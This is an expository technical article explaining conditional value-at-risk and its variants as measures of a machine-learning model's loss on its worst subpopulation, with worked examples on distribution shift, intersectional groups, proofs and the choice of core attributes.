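# Conditional value-at-risk and its higher-order variants as measures of a model's loss on its worst subpopulation

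## Average loss, the loss distribution and shifted populations

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of losses. The idea comes from finance, where it might be used to average the worst 5% of a portfolio's possible losses. For a machine-learning model, CVaR is also the highest average loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the population the test cases came from, so it bears on how the model may perform when the mix of cases changes. Higher-order variants raise each loss's excess over a threshold to a power before averaging. They cover smaller subpopulations and give larger values.

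### Losses and their average

A loss, written ℓ, measures how badly a model did on one case; higher is worse. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a drug dose, the usual loss is the squared or absolute difference between the prediction and the true value. For a classifier, which gives a probability to each possible class, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.90 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.37 gives a loss of about 1.0.

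To test a model, one runs it on cases that played no part in its training and averages the losses. The result estimates the expected loss over the test population P, meaning the population from which the test cases came. Suppose that P consists of four groups:

| Group | Share of P | Mean loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
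| D | 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| All | 100% | | 0.17 |

The average loss is 0.17. A model with a loss of exactly 0.17 on every case would have the same average, so the average alone does not show that the loss on group D is nearly six times as high. Group D also has little effect on the average. Halving its loss lowers the average by 0.01, as does cutting group A's loss by a seventh, so a developer who looks only at the average has no more reason to do the first than the second.

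Royset (2022), in the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, argues that the average is still the right measure when a decision-maker repeats the decision many times, cares about average performance rather than fluctuations, and has good reason to trust the assumed probabilities. His counterexample is a driverless car, which has to perform well nearly all the time, however excellent its other journeys are.

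Models that make predictions about people often fail those conditions too. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of models that predict hospital outcomes such as death and readmission, starts from the observation that a clinical model can be accurate on average and underperform drastically for some patients. In language data, the cause is often an abundance of easy examples. Large text collections mix many domains, and Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that a model trained for average performance does well on the easy examples at the expense of the hard domains. A group may also be underrepresented in the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, cite the more than 10,000 cancer trials funded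 by the US National Cancer Institute, in which less than 5% of participants were non-white.

### The loss distribution and its quantiles

The loss distribution gives, for every number t, the share of cases whose loss is at most t. It keeps the information that the average discards, which is most of what a test measures. If every case in the example has exactly the mean loss of its group (a simplification, since real losses also vary within groups), then 70% of cases have a loss of at most 0.1, 90% at most 0.2, 98% at most 0.5, and all of them at most 1.0.

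A quantile is a point on this scale. Throughout, the level α, a number between 0 and 1, is the size of the bad tail, so a small α means a concern with few and very bad cases. The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest loss that at least a share 1 − α of cases do not exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min\{\,t : P(\ell \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\,\}.$$

At α = 0.10 the value-at-risk of the four groups is 0.2, because 90% of cases have a loss no higher than that. At α = 0.05 it is 0.5, and at α = 0.01 it is 1.0.

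Value-at-risk marks where the tail begins but not how far it extends. If the loss in group D were 10 instead of 1, the average would rise from 0.17 to 0.35, while the value-at-risk at α = 0.05 would stay at 0.5. Value-at-risk can even make the loss with the longer bad tail look safer. Royset constructs two random losses with the same mean and standard deviation, where the first can reach 1 and the second never exceeds 1/3. For a tail of 20%, the value-at-risk is 0.106 for the first and 0.122 for the second. The CVaR is the average loss over the whole tail. For the worst 20%, it is 0.404 for the first and 0.230 for the second, which puts them in the order most people would want.

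Notation varies across the literature, which regularly causes errors. Here α is the share of cases in the tail, so α = 1 gives the plain average, and the CVaR rises towards the largest possible loss as α shrinks towards 0. Many authors, including Royset, instead write α for the share of cases below the tail, so their α lies near 1. Royset's 0.8-superquantile is the CVaR at α = 0.2 in this report, and a "95% CVaR" in a bank's risk report is the CVaR at α = 0.05.

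Tail measures came to machine learning from finance. A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number, and banks and insurers first wanted such rules to work out the reserves they needed against future losses. According to Royset, the rules spread over about 25 years to engineering design, defence planning, operations management and statistics. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and superquantile. A classifier's tail consists of cases already in the test set, which may have something in common, rather than events that may never happen, as a bank's does. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) studied data from a hidden mixture of populations and used CVaR to find a model that performs tolerably on each of them. *First-order Optimization for Superquantile-based Supervised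 Learning* (2020) used an equivalent form of CVaR that reweights the training examples, and linked it to performance under changed conditions. Also in 2020, Duchi and colleagues applied CVaR to the expected loss given a case's recorded features instead of to the raw loss. These three works are about training, while Li and colleagues took up the narrower task of evaluating an existing model.

### Shifted populations as reweightings

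Distribution shift is a difference between the population on which a model is tested and the population on which it is used, and it can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues examined neural networks that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. One standard network correctly classified 61% of held-out images from the years up to 2013, 53% of images from 2016 to 2018, and only 33% of the African images from that later period.

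The most tractable kind of shift changes how common each sort of case is and nothing else. Write Q for the shifted population. The likelihood ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which Q reweights each case of P: a ratio of 2 means that cases of that sort are twice as common in Q as they were in the test. The expected loss under Q is then a weighted average over the old population,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{dQ}{dP}\,\ell\right],$$

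with weights that are never negative and that average 1 over P. Suppose the model goes into use where groups C and D are more common than they were in the test:

| Group | Share of P | Likelihood ratio | Share of Q | Mean loss | Contribution under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.8 | 56% | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| B | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| C | 8% | 2 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| D | 2% | 4 | 8% | 1.0 | 0.080 |
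| All | 100% | | 100% | | 0.256 |

The average loss goes from 0.17 to 0.256, a rise of half, although the model performs exactly as before within every group.

The shifted population in the table was already present inside the test population, as a part of it. Take 1,000 test cases: 700 from A, 200 from B, 80 from C and 20 from D. Set aside 140 of the first group, 50 of the second, 40 of the third and all 20 of the last. These 250 cases have exactly the make-up of Q. In general, Q is a mixture component of P with weight a if

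$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$$

for some other population Q′, which is whatever remains. Such a component is what "a subpopulation of share a" means in this literature. Membership may be partial. Here the component takes a fifth of group A, a quarter of B, half of C and the whole of D. The remaining 750 cases have an average loss of about 0.141, and weighting the two averages by 0.25 and 0.75 gives back 0.17.

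Rearranging the equation gives (1 − a)Q′ = P − aQ. Since Q′ cannot be negative anywhere, a·dQ/dP cannot exceed 1, so Q is a component of weight a exactly when its likelihood ratio is at most 1/a everywhere. The largest ratio in the table is 4, so Q can make up at most 25% of P. A population consisting only of group D has a ratio of 50 on that group and a share of 2%. Setting a minimum share is therefore equivalent to limiting how many times more common a shift can make any kind of case.

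This description does not cover two kinds of change. First, the new population may include a kind of case that the test population lacked. If the test had included nobody from group D, no set of weights would have revealed its loss of 1.0. Second, the losses within a group may change. Duchi and colleagues initially assume that the relation between a case's features and its correct label stays the same when the mix of features shifts. They consider this reasonable when human annotators produce the label by looking at the features, but too optimistic for a task like predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where income or location may affect the outcome, differ between groups and be missing from the data. The fall in accuracy on the later satellite images could come from any of these changes, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

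### Why a list of groups misses intersections

Checking how a model performs on particular groups by computing an average loss for each requires data on group membership, which is often unavailable. Privacy concerns can keep demographic information out of a dataset, and Duchi and colleagues note that United States law bars lenders from asking loan applicants about race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules.

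Even with complete records, the groups that come to mind first tend to be defined by a single attribute, and a model can fail on a combination of attributes without failing visibly on any one of them. Suppose the four groups come from two clinics that use the model, the first with mostly younger patients and the second with mostly older ones. Let A be the younger patients at the first clinic, B the older patients at the second, C the older patients at the first, and D the younger patients at the second. An auditor who splits the test set by age finds an average loss of 0.125 for younger patients and 0.286 for older ones. Splitting by clinic gives 0.141 and 0.273. All four averages are below 0.29, but the younger patients at the second clinic have a loss of 1.0. They make up only 2 of the 72 percentage points of younger patients, so the average for younger patients mostly reflects the good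 results in group A. The auditor would also conclude that the model serves older patients worst, although the group with the highest loss is young.

Li and colleagues show the same pattern in data on Warfarin, a widely used blood thinner. The right dose can vary up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can have serious side effects. The data come from an international consortium whose study, *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), built a dosing algorithm from the clinical and genetic records of 4,043 patients. Li and colleagues used 4,788 patients after dropping incomplete records, and measured the best available prediction model's squared error on the square root of the dose. They plotted the average error by age, by race, and by age and race together. The error varies far more across the combinations than across either attribute alone. Similarly,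 performance on the satellite data is much the same across regions and across years, but differs substantially across combinations of region and year.

Some of that extra variation is inevitable. A group's mean is a weighted average of the means of its parts, so splitting the group can never lower the highest mean. Smaller cells also have noisier averages, so a bar chart of intersections overstates the true spread to some degree. Intersections are still worth checking, because single attributes would have missed the failure in the clinic example even with unlimited data.

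Listing every intersection is also impractical because the number of intersections grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, which would leave an average of fewer than five of the 4,788 Warfarin patients in each. A continuous attribute such as age has no natural groups, so someone has to choose the cut-offs. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) studies how many samples such testing requires. It proposes replacing the largest gap over all groups with a criterion that uses CVaR, which gives a weaker guarantee but takes fewer samples to check.

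Li and colleagues choose a minimum share α and the attributes that may define a subpopulation. They then look for the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least that share of the population, including intersections that nobody listed in advance.

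## Conditional value-at-risk as the loss of the worst subpopulation

A population has infinitely many subpopulations of share α or more, but the one with the highest average loss is easy to find if a subpopulation may contain any cases at all. One puts the cases in order of loss and takes them from the worst end until they make up a share α. In the four-group example, the worst 20% consists of all of group D (2% of the population), all of group C (8%) and half of group B (10%). Its average loss is

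$$\frac{0.02\times 1.0+0.08\times 0.5+0.10\times 0.2}{0.20}=0.40,$$

which is the CVaR at α = 0.20. The same procedure gives 0.60 for the worst 10%, 0.70 for the worst 5% and 1.00 for the worst 2%.

### Three formulas for one number

Imagine all the cases in a line, worst first. The value-at-risk at level t is the loss a share t of the way along the line. In the example it is 1.0 for the first 2% of the line, 0.5 up to the 10% mark, 0.2 up to the 30% mark and 0.1 from there on. CVaR is the average of these quantiles over the first α of the line:

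$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_t(\ell)\,dt.$$

This is the procedure above in symbols. It requires sorting the losses, which is awkward for someone who wants to choose a decision with a low CVaR, because the order changes with every decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, had this problem with financial portfolios and found a formula that needs no sorting:

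$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

Here η is a threshold, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if the loss is below it. For the four groups at α = 0.20, the expression in braces takes these values:

| Threshold η | Mean excess over η | Mean excess divided by α | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
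| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The lowest total is 0.40, at η = 0.2, which is also the value-at-risk. A small increase in η raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(ℓ > η)/α, because only losses above η have their excess reduced. The total therefore falls while more than a share α of cases have losses above η, and rises once fewer than α do. Between 0.1 and 0.2 that share is 30%, so the total falls, and between 0.2 and 0.5 it is 10%, so the total rises.

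The remaining formula is a worst case over shifted populations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\max\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;:\;\frac{dQ}{dP}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\text{ everywhere}\right\}.$$

At α = 0.20, conditional value-at-risk is the model's highest possible average loss on any population in which no kind of case is more than five times as common as in the test data.

### Why the formulas agree

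The argument assumes only that the loss has a finite average absolute value. The first step is to show that the populations satisfying the constraint in the worst-case formula, a likelihood ratio of at most 1/α, are exactly the subpopulations of share at least α. As the previous section showed, a component of weight a has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/a, which is at most 1/α if a is at least α. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is nowhere negative, so Q is a component of P with weight α.

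Next, take any such population Q and any threshold η. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell-\eta]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{dQ}{dP}(\ell-\eta)_+\right]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big].$$

The first inequality holds because replacing negative numbers by zero cannot lower an average, and the second because the ratio is at most 1/α. So every total in the table is an upper bound on the average loss of any subpopulation of share at least α. A badly chosen threshold still gives a valid bound, but a higher one than necessary. For example, η = 0.3 gives 0.45 instead of 0.40.

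To show that the highest average loss and the lowest total are equal, it is enough to find one population and one threshold for which both inequalities become equalities. Let the threshold be q, the value-at-risk at level α, and give each case the weight

$$\frac{dQ^*}{dP}=\begin{cases}1/\alpha & \text{if } \ell>q,\\[2pt] w & \text{if } \ell=q,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } \ell<q,\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad w=\frac{\alpha-P(\ell>q)}{\alpha\,P(\ell=q)}.$$

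This choice of w makes the weights average 1 over P. It also keeps them within the bound. By the definition of the quantile, at most a share α of cases have a loss above q and at least a share α have a loss of q or more, so w lies between 0 and 1/α. (If no share of the population has a loss of exactly q, then exactly α lies above q and w has no effect.) The first inequality is an equality because Q* contains no cases with a loss below q. The second is an equality because every case with a positive excess has the full weight 1/α. The average loss under Q* therefore equals the total at η = q. Since no allowed subpopulation's average loss can exceed the total at any threshold, Q* is the worst subpopulation and q is a minimising threshold.

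The average of quantiles follows in one more step. Drawing a case at random amounts to picking a random position t along the line and reading off the loss there. Losses are at least q up to position α and at most q after it, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-q)_+\big]=\int_0^\alpha\big(\mathrm{VaR}_t(\ell)-q\big)\,dt=\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_t(\ell)\,dt-\alpha q.$$

Dividing by α and adding q turns the left side into the total at η = q and the right side into the average of the upper quantiles.

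Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, instead prove the minimum formula by computing the slope of the total on each side of every threshold. The proof using weights has the advantage of also identifying the worst subpopulation.

### The worst-case weights and partial membership

For the four groups at α = 0.20, q is 0.2, and the formula for w gives (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.20 × 0.20) = 2.5.

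| Group | Share of P | Weight | Part of the group that belongs | Share of Q* | Mean loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | none | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 2.5 | half | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| C | 8% | 5 | all | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| D | 2% | 5 | all | 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| All | 100% | | | 100% | | 0.40 |

Group D has by far the highest loss but makes up only a tenth of the worst subpopulation, since a group with a 2% share can fill at most a tenth of a 20% component. Half of the subpopulation comes from group B, on which the model does fairly well. At this level, the CVaR depends more on the loss of group C than on that of group D.

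Multiplying a case's weight by α gives the probability that it belongs to the subpopulation, which is 0 for group A, one half for B, and 1 for C and D. Among 1,000 test cases, for example, one could include half of group B by giving 100 of its 200 cases weight 5 and leaving out the others, or by giving all 200 weight 2.5. Rockafellar and Royset (2015) show in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures* that any division of the weight among the tied cases gives the same maximum, provided that no weight exceeds 1/α and the total stays the same.

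Partial membership affects the answer. If each group had to be included or excluded as a whole, the worst combination with a share of at least 20% would be B, C and D, with an average loss of 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. C and D alone average 0.60 but make up only 10%. The worst conditional expectation, an all-or-nothing measure of this kind, appeared in finance before the general definition of CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider it impractical because it can be computed only in very narrow circumstances. Allowing groups to be divided replaces a search through combinations with a single sort.

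Half of group B is a realistic subpopulation if the group consists of thousands of patients, because a new clinic could easily draw on half of them. A single test case cannot be split this way, but the fraction then hardly matters. The worst 5% of 1,050 test cases is 52.5 cases, so the calculation takes the 52 worst and counts the next one at half weight.

### Quantiles, tail means and distributions with jumps

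Raising group D's loss from 1 to 10 leaves the value-at-risk at α = 0.05 unchanged, as the previous section noted, but it raises the CVaR from 0.70 to 4.30.

For some distributions this difference has no practical consequences. When losses are normally distributed, the value-at-risk and CVaR both equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.64 and 2.06 respectively at α = 0.05. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this fact in the 1999 paper to check their method. If losses are normal and α is at most one half, minimising the value-at-risk, the CVaR or the variance among portfolios with the same expected return leads to the same portfolio. A good classifier's losses are far from normally distributed. Most are close to zero and a few are large, so the value-at-risk and CVaR can easily rank two models differently.

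CVaR also differs from a quantity that many texts use to explain it, the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. The two agree when no single loss value accounts for a positive share of the population. The 1999 paper assumed as much, for simplicity, and left other distributions to later work. With a positive share at one value, the distribution function has a jump there, and a level α can fall in the middle of the jump. In the example, the 20% mark falls halfway through group B. The mean loss at or above the quantile takes in the whole of B, and so describes the worst 30% instead of the worst 20%:

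$$\frac{0.20\times0.2+0.08\times0.5+0.02\times1.0}{0.30}=0.33.$$

Taking only the losses strictly above the quantile leaves out B and gives 0.60, the average for the worst 10%. Neither describes the worst 20%. In the 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev solved this problem by splitting the group at the quantile. Their definition takes the part of the distribution function between the heights 1 − α and 1 and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. This gives a new loss distribution, whose mean is CVaR. In the example, the new distribution consists of 50% group B, 40% group C and 10% group D, the same make-up as Q*.

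Here are the four quantities at several levels:

| α | Value-at-risk | Mean at or above it | CVaR | Mean strictly above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

CVaR lies between the two tail means when both exist. It is a weighted average of the value-at-risk and the mean loss strictly above it, and the weights are the shares of the worst subpopulation with losses at and above the value-at-risk. In the worst 20%, half of the losses equal the value-at-risk of 0.2 and the other half are larger, with a mean of 0.6, so the CVaR is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. In the worst 5%, three fifths of the losses equal the value-at-risk of 0.5 and the rest have a mean of 1.0, so the CVaR is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4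 × 1.0 = 0.70.

In the 2% row, the simpler definition gives 0.60, although the worst 2% of the population is group D, with a loss of 1.0. The quantile at that level is still 0.5, so the mean at or above it includes all of group C. The simpler definition can understate the loss by a larger factor when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases. At α = 0.20 the quantile is 0, so the mean at or above it covers every case and equals the ordinary error rate, 0.10. The CVaR is 0.50, since half of the worst 20% of cases are errors.

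Jumps also make the simpler quantities unstable. As α falls slightly below 10%, the value-at-risk rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the mean at or above it from 0.33 to 0.60, but the CVaR hardly changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the CVaR always varies continuously with the level, and they attribute this to the minimum formula. The value-at-risk is the threshold that minimises the total (the smallest such threshold, if there are several), and the CVaR is the minimum total. At α = 0.10, every threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the same minimum total of 0.60, so the graph of the total is flat there. A slight change in α tilts this flat stretch, which moves the best threshold from one end to the other but barely changes the minimum total.

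In practice, these details matter most for test sets, because the loss distribution over a finite set of cases consists entirely of jumps. With thousands of distinct losses, each jump is tiny and the definitions nearly coincide, but they diverge when many cases share a loss. The terms are also ambiguous. Tail value-at-risk is often a synonym for CVaR, but it can also refer to the mean loss at or above the quantile, and "mean shortfall" can refer to the mean loss strictly above it. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, still introduce CVaR as the mean at or above the quantile. The error matters little there because they then use the minimum formula, which they note is valid without continuity. Li and colleagues define the worst subpopulation by giving every case at or above the quantile the full weight 1/α, which is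 right only if there is no jump at the quantile. In the example, this would give group B a weight of 5, and the subpopulation's shares would add up to 150%.

### From the average to the worst loss

At α = 1, the likelihood ratio can be at most 1. It must also average 1 over P, so it equals 1 everywhere, and the only permitted population is P itself. The CVaR is therefore the average loss, 0.17. Lowering α raises the bound, which permits more populations without excluding any, so the CVaR can only rise or stay the same.

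As α approaches 0, the CVaR approaches the largest loss in the population. It cannot exceed that loss because it is an average, and it cannot be lower than the value-at-risk, which also approaches the largest loss. The CVaR can reach the largest loss while α is still above 0. In the example, group D makes up 2% of the population, so the CVaR is already 1.00 at α = 0.02 and remains 1.00 for smaller α.

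Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because it grows indefinitely as the probability on the correct class nears zero. If that probability were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the CVaR of the cross-entropy would be 1 + ln(1/α). That is 1.0 for the plain average, 3.3 for the worst 10% and 5.6 for the worst 1%, and it grows without limit as α nears zero. On a finite test set of n cases, CVaR cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss for any α of 1/n or less. A very small α therefore makes the measure depend heavily on a few data points, which may be serious failures or mislabelled examples.

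Between the extremes, the mean and standard deviation already limit how large the CVaR can be. In the present notation, the bounds that Rockafellar and Royset give are

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)\;\le\;\min\left\{\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\frac{\sigma(\ell)}{\sqrt{\alpha}},\;\sup\ell\right\},$$

where σ(ℓ) is the standard deviation of the loss and sup ℓ its largest possible value. The standard deviation in the example is about 0.16, so the upper bound is 0.53 at α = 0.20, against an actual CVaR of 0.40, and 0.89 at α = 0.05, against 0.70. This is useful when an evaluation publishes a mean and a standard deviation but not the individual losses.

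### What the number guarantees for a named group

If a group makes up a share p of the test population, the distribution restricted to that group has a likelihood ratio of 1/p inside the group and 0 outside, relative to the full population. When p is at least α, this ratio is at most 1/α, so the group's mean loss cannot exceed the CVaR at level α. This holds even if nobody has named the group in advance or recorded who belongs to it. For example, a CVaR of 0.40 at α = 0.20 means that every group with a share of at least 20% has a mean loss of at most 0.40, including groups defined by intersections of attributes or by information missing from the data.

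The same bound applies to a population the model is later used on, provided that only the mix of cases has changed. In the shifted population from the previous section, group D was four times as common as in the test, and the average loss was 0.256. The likelihood ratio never exceeded 4, so the CVaR at α = 0.25 would have bounded that loss in advance, at 0.36.

CVaR gives very little protection to groups smaller than α. Groups C and D have mean losses of 0.5 and 1.0, both above the bound of 0.40 that holds for groups of 20% or more. If losses are never negative, the total loss of a group with population share p < α is at most the total loss of the worst α, so the group's mean loss is at most α/p times the CVaR. For group D this bound is 0.20/0.02 × 0.40 = 4, which is uninformative because no loss in the population exceeds 1.

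For most groups above the minimum share, the bound is valid but loose. The next table compares each group's mean loss with the CVaR at that group's own share, which is the tightest CVaR bound for the group. The clinics and age bands are from the earlier audit.

| Group | Share | Mean loss | CVaR at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic (A and C) | 78% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Younger patients (A and D) | 72% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
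| Older patients (B and C) | 28% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Second clinic (B and D) | 22% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| A | 70% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 8% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| D | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only group D reaches its bound, because only it consists of exactly the worst cases for its size. A group defined by age, clinic or diagnosis normally contains many cases on which the model does well. If a group's membership is unrelated to the loss, its expected mean loss is 0.17 whatever its size, while the bound is 0.40 for a share of 20% and 1.00 for a share of 2%. Some subpopulation of share α always attains the bound, so the bound can be lowered only by ruling out some subpopulations.

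A good reason to rule out some subpopulations is that real losses vary within a group, partly by chance, so the worst subpopulation includes unlucky cases along with badly served ones. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases has a CVaR of 0.50 at α = 0.20 whether its errors fall evenly on all kinds of people or all fall on one fifth of the population, for whom it is wrong half the time. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so it adds no information beyond the error rate. Li and colleagues distinguish the two situations by replacing each case's loss with the model's expected loss given chosen attributes of the case before taking the CVaR.

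## Choosing the attributes that define a subpopulation

The core attributes, written Z, are the variables that may decide who belongs to a subpopulation. They can be a patient's age and clinic, the length of a prompt, or even a written description of the input. The conditional loss is the model's expected loss given those attributes:

$$\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid Z].$$

If membership in a subpopulation Q depends only on Z, all cases with the same attributes get the same weight, so the likelihood ratio is some function h(Z). The average loss of Q is then

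$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[h(Z)\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[h(Z)\,\mu(Z)],$$

because a weight that is constant within each value of Z acts only on the average loss there. The proof in the previous section goes through with μ(Z) in place of ℓ. The highest average loss over all subpopulations of share at least α that Z can define is therefore the CVaR of μ(Z), and this is the worst-case subpopulation loss. A test reveals individual losses but not μ(Z), which the tester has to estimate from them.

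By contrast, the CVaR of individual losses lets membership in the subpopulation depend on anything that affects the loss, including the correct label and any random error in recording that label.

### From single cases to a few named variables

Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mean losses of the four groups are then error rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and the overall error rate is 17%. Here is the worst-case subpopulation loss for several choices of Z, with the clinics and age bands from the earlier audit:

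| Core attributes | α = 0.20 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and label | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Age and clinic (the four groups) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Age only | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Clinic only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the attributes determine the loss, so μ(Z) equals the loss and the worst 20% contains every error. In the last row, the attributes do not distinguish between cases, so μ(Z) equals the overall average loss for every case.

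Coarser attributes can never raise the value. Z′ is coarser than Z if Z determines Z′, as age and clinic together determine age. A weight that depends only on Z′ also depends only on Z, so Z can define every subpopulation that Z′ can. The maximum for Z′ is therefore taken over a subset of the subpopulations for Z and cannot be higher. Adding an attribute unrelated to the loss, such as the last digit of a record number, does not change the value, because μ(Z) stays the same.

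Using fewer core attributes lowers the bound but also narrows the guarantee. With clinic as the only core attribute, the bound at α = 0.20 is 0.27. Older patients make up 28% of the population and have an error rate of 0.29, but the bound does not cover them because clinic alone cannot define them.

Li and colleagues describe a range of choices for Z, from the input and label together down to a single variable. Using the whole input without the label falls in between, but in classification it may be equivalent to using both. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, assume that each input has only one true label. If so, the input determines whether the model is right, and conditioning on it leaves no variation in the loss to average over.

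Results from language modelling show why someone might define subpopulations by topic rather than allow any group of sentences. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news and tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, for which lower is better. A model trained only on reviews reached 32. With nine news sentences for every review sentence, ordinary training gave 43, while minimising the CVaR of individual sentences at α = 0.20 gave more than 80. The paper attributes this increase to the worst-case group, which can consist entirely of garbled sentences unlike any text the model would encounter in use. When Oren and colleagues instead sorted the sentences into ten topics by vocabulary and let only the mix of topics shift, with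 a correction for each topic's difficulty, perplexity was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

### Why 0–1 loss needs core attributes

The CVaR of a 0–1 loss is min(1, e/α), where e is the error rate. It ranks models exactly as accuracy does, except that all models with an error rate of α or more tie at 1. At α = 0.10, models with error rates of 12% and 40% both have a CVaR of 1.

Replacing CVaR with another summary of the same errors does not help. A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of losses, and for a 0–1 loss the error rate fixes the whole distribution. Every law-invariant measure is therefore some function φ(e). Suppose also that the measure is monotone, meaning that raising losses never lowers it. Take two error rates with e₁ ≤ e₂, draw a number U evenly between 0 and 1, and set

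$$\ell_1=\mathbf{1}\{U\le e_1\},\qquad \ell_2=\mathbf{1}\{U\le e_2\}.$$

These losses have the two required distributions, and ℓ₁ never exceeds ℓ₂. Monotonicity then gives φ(e₁) ≤ φ(e₂). So no monotone, law-invariant measure can be lower for the less accurate model, although it may be equal for both.

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that under 0–1 loss, a model with the lowest error rate is also optimal for many of the measures in use, including quantiles and the tilted risk. The tilted risk, a rescaled logarithm of the average of exponentiated losses, rises strictly with the error rate, so models with different error rates never tie. Using a non-monotonic measure is a poor way to avoid this problem. For example, the variance of the 0–1 loss is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so a classifier that is wrong on 90% of cases scores the same as one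 that is wrong on 10%.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied uncertainty sets that limit an f-divergence, which is the average over P of a convex function of the likelihood ratio. They proved that the worst-case error rate over such a set ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 1. A developer who tunes a model's settings on the worst-case error rate will therefore pick the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

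Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, add that achieving a low worst-case error rate still requires more data than achieving a low ordinary error rate. In the Cressie–Read family, the convex function that defines the divergence grows like the k-th power of the likelihood ratio. If some classifier under consideration makes no errors, the number of training cases needed to bring the ordinary error rate below ε grows like 1/ε. For the worst-case error rate, it grows like (1/ε)^(k/(k − 1)), which is 1/ε² for k = 2. Reweighting can multiply a small error rate many times, so the learner has to make the ordinary rate much lower.

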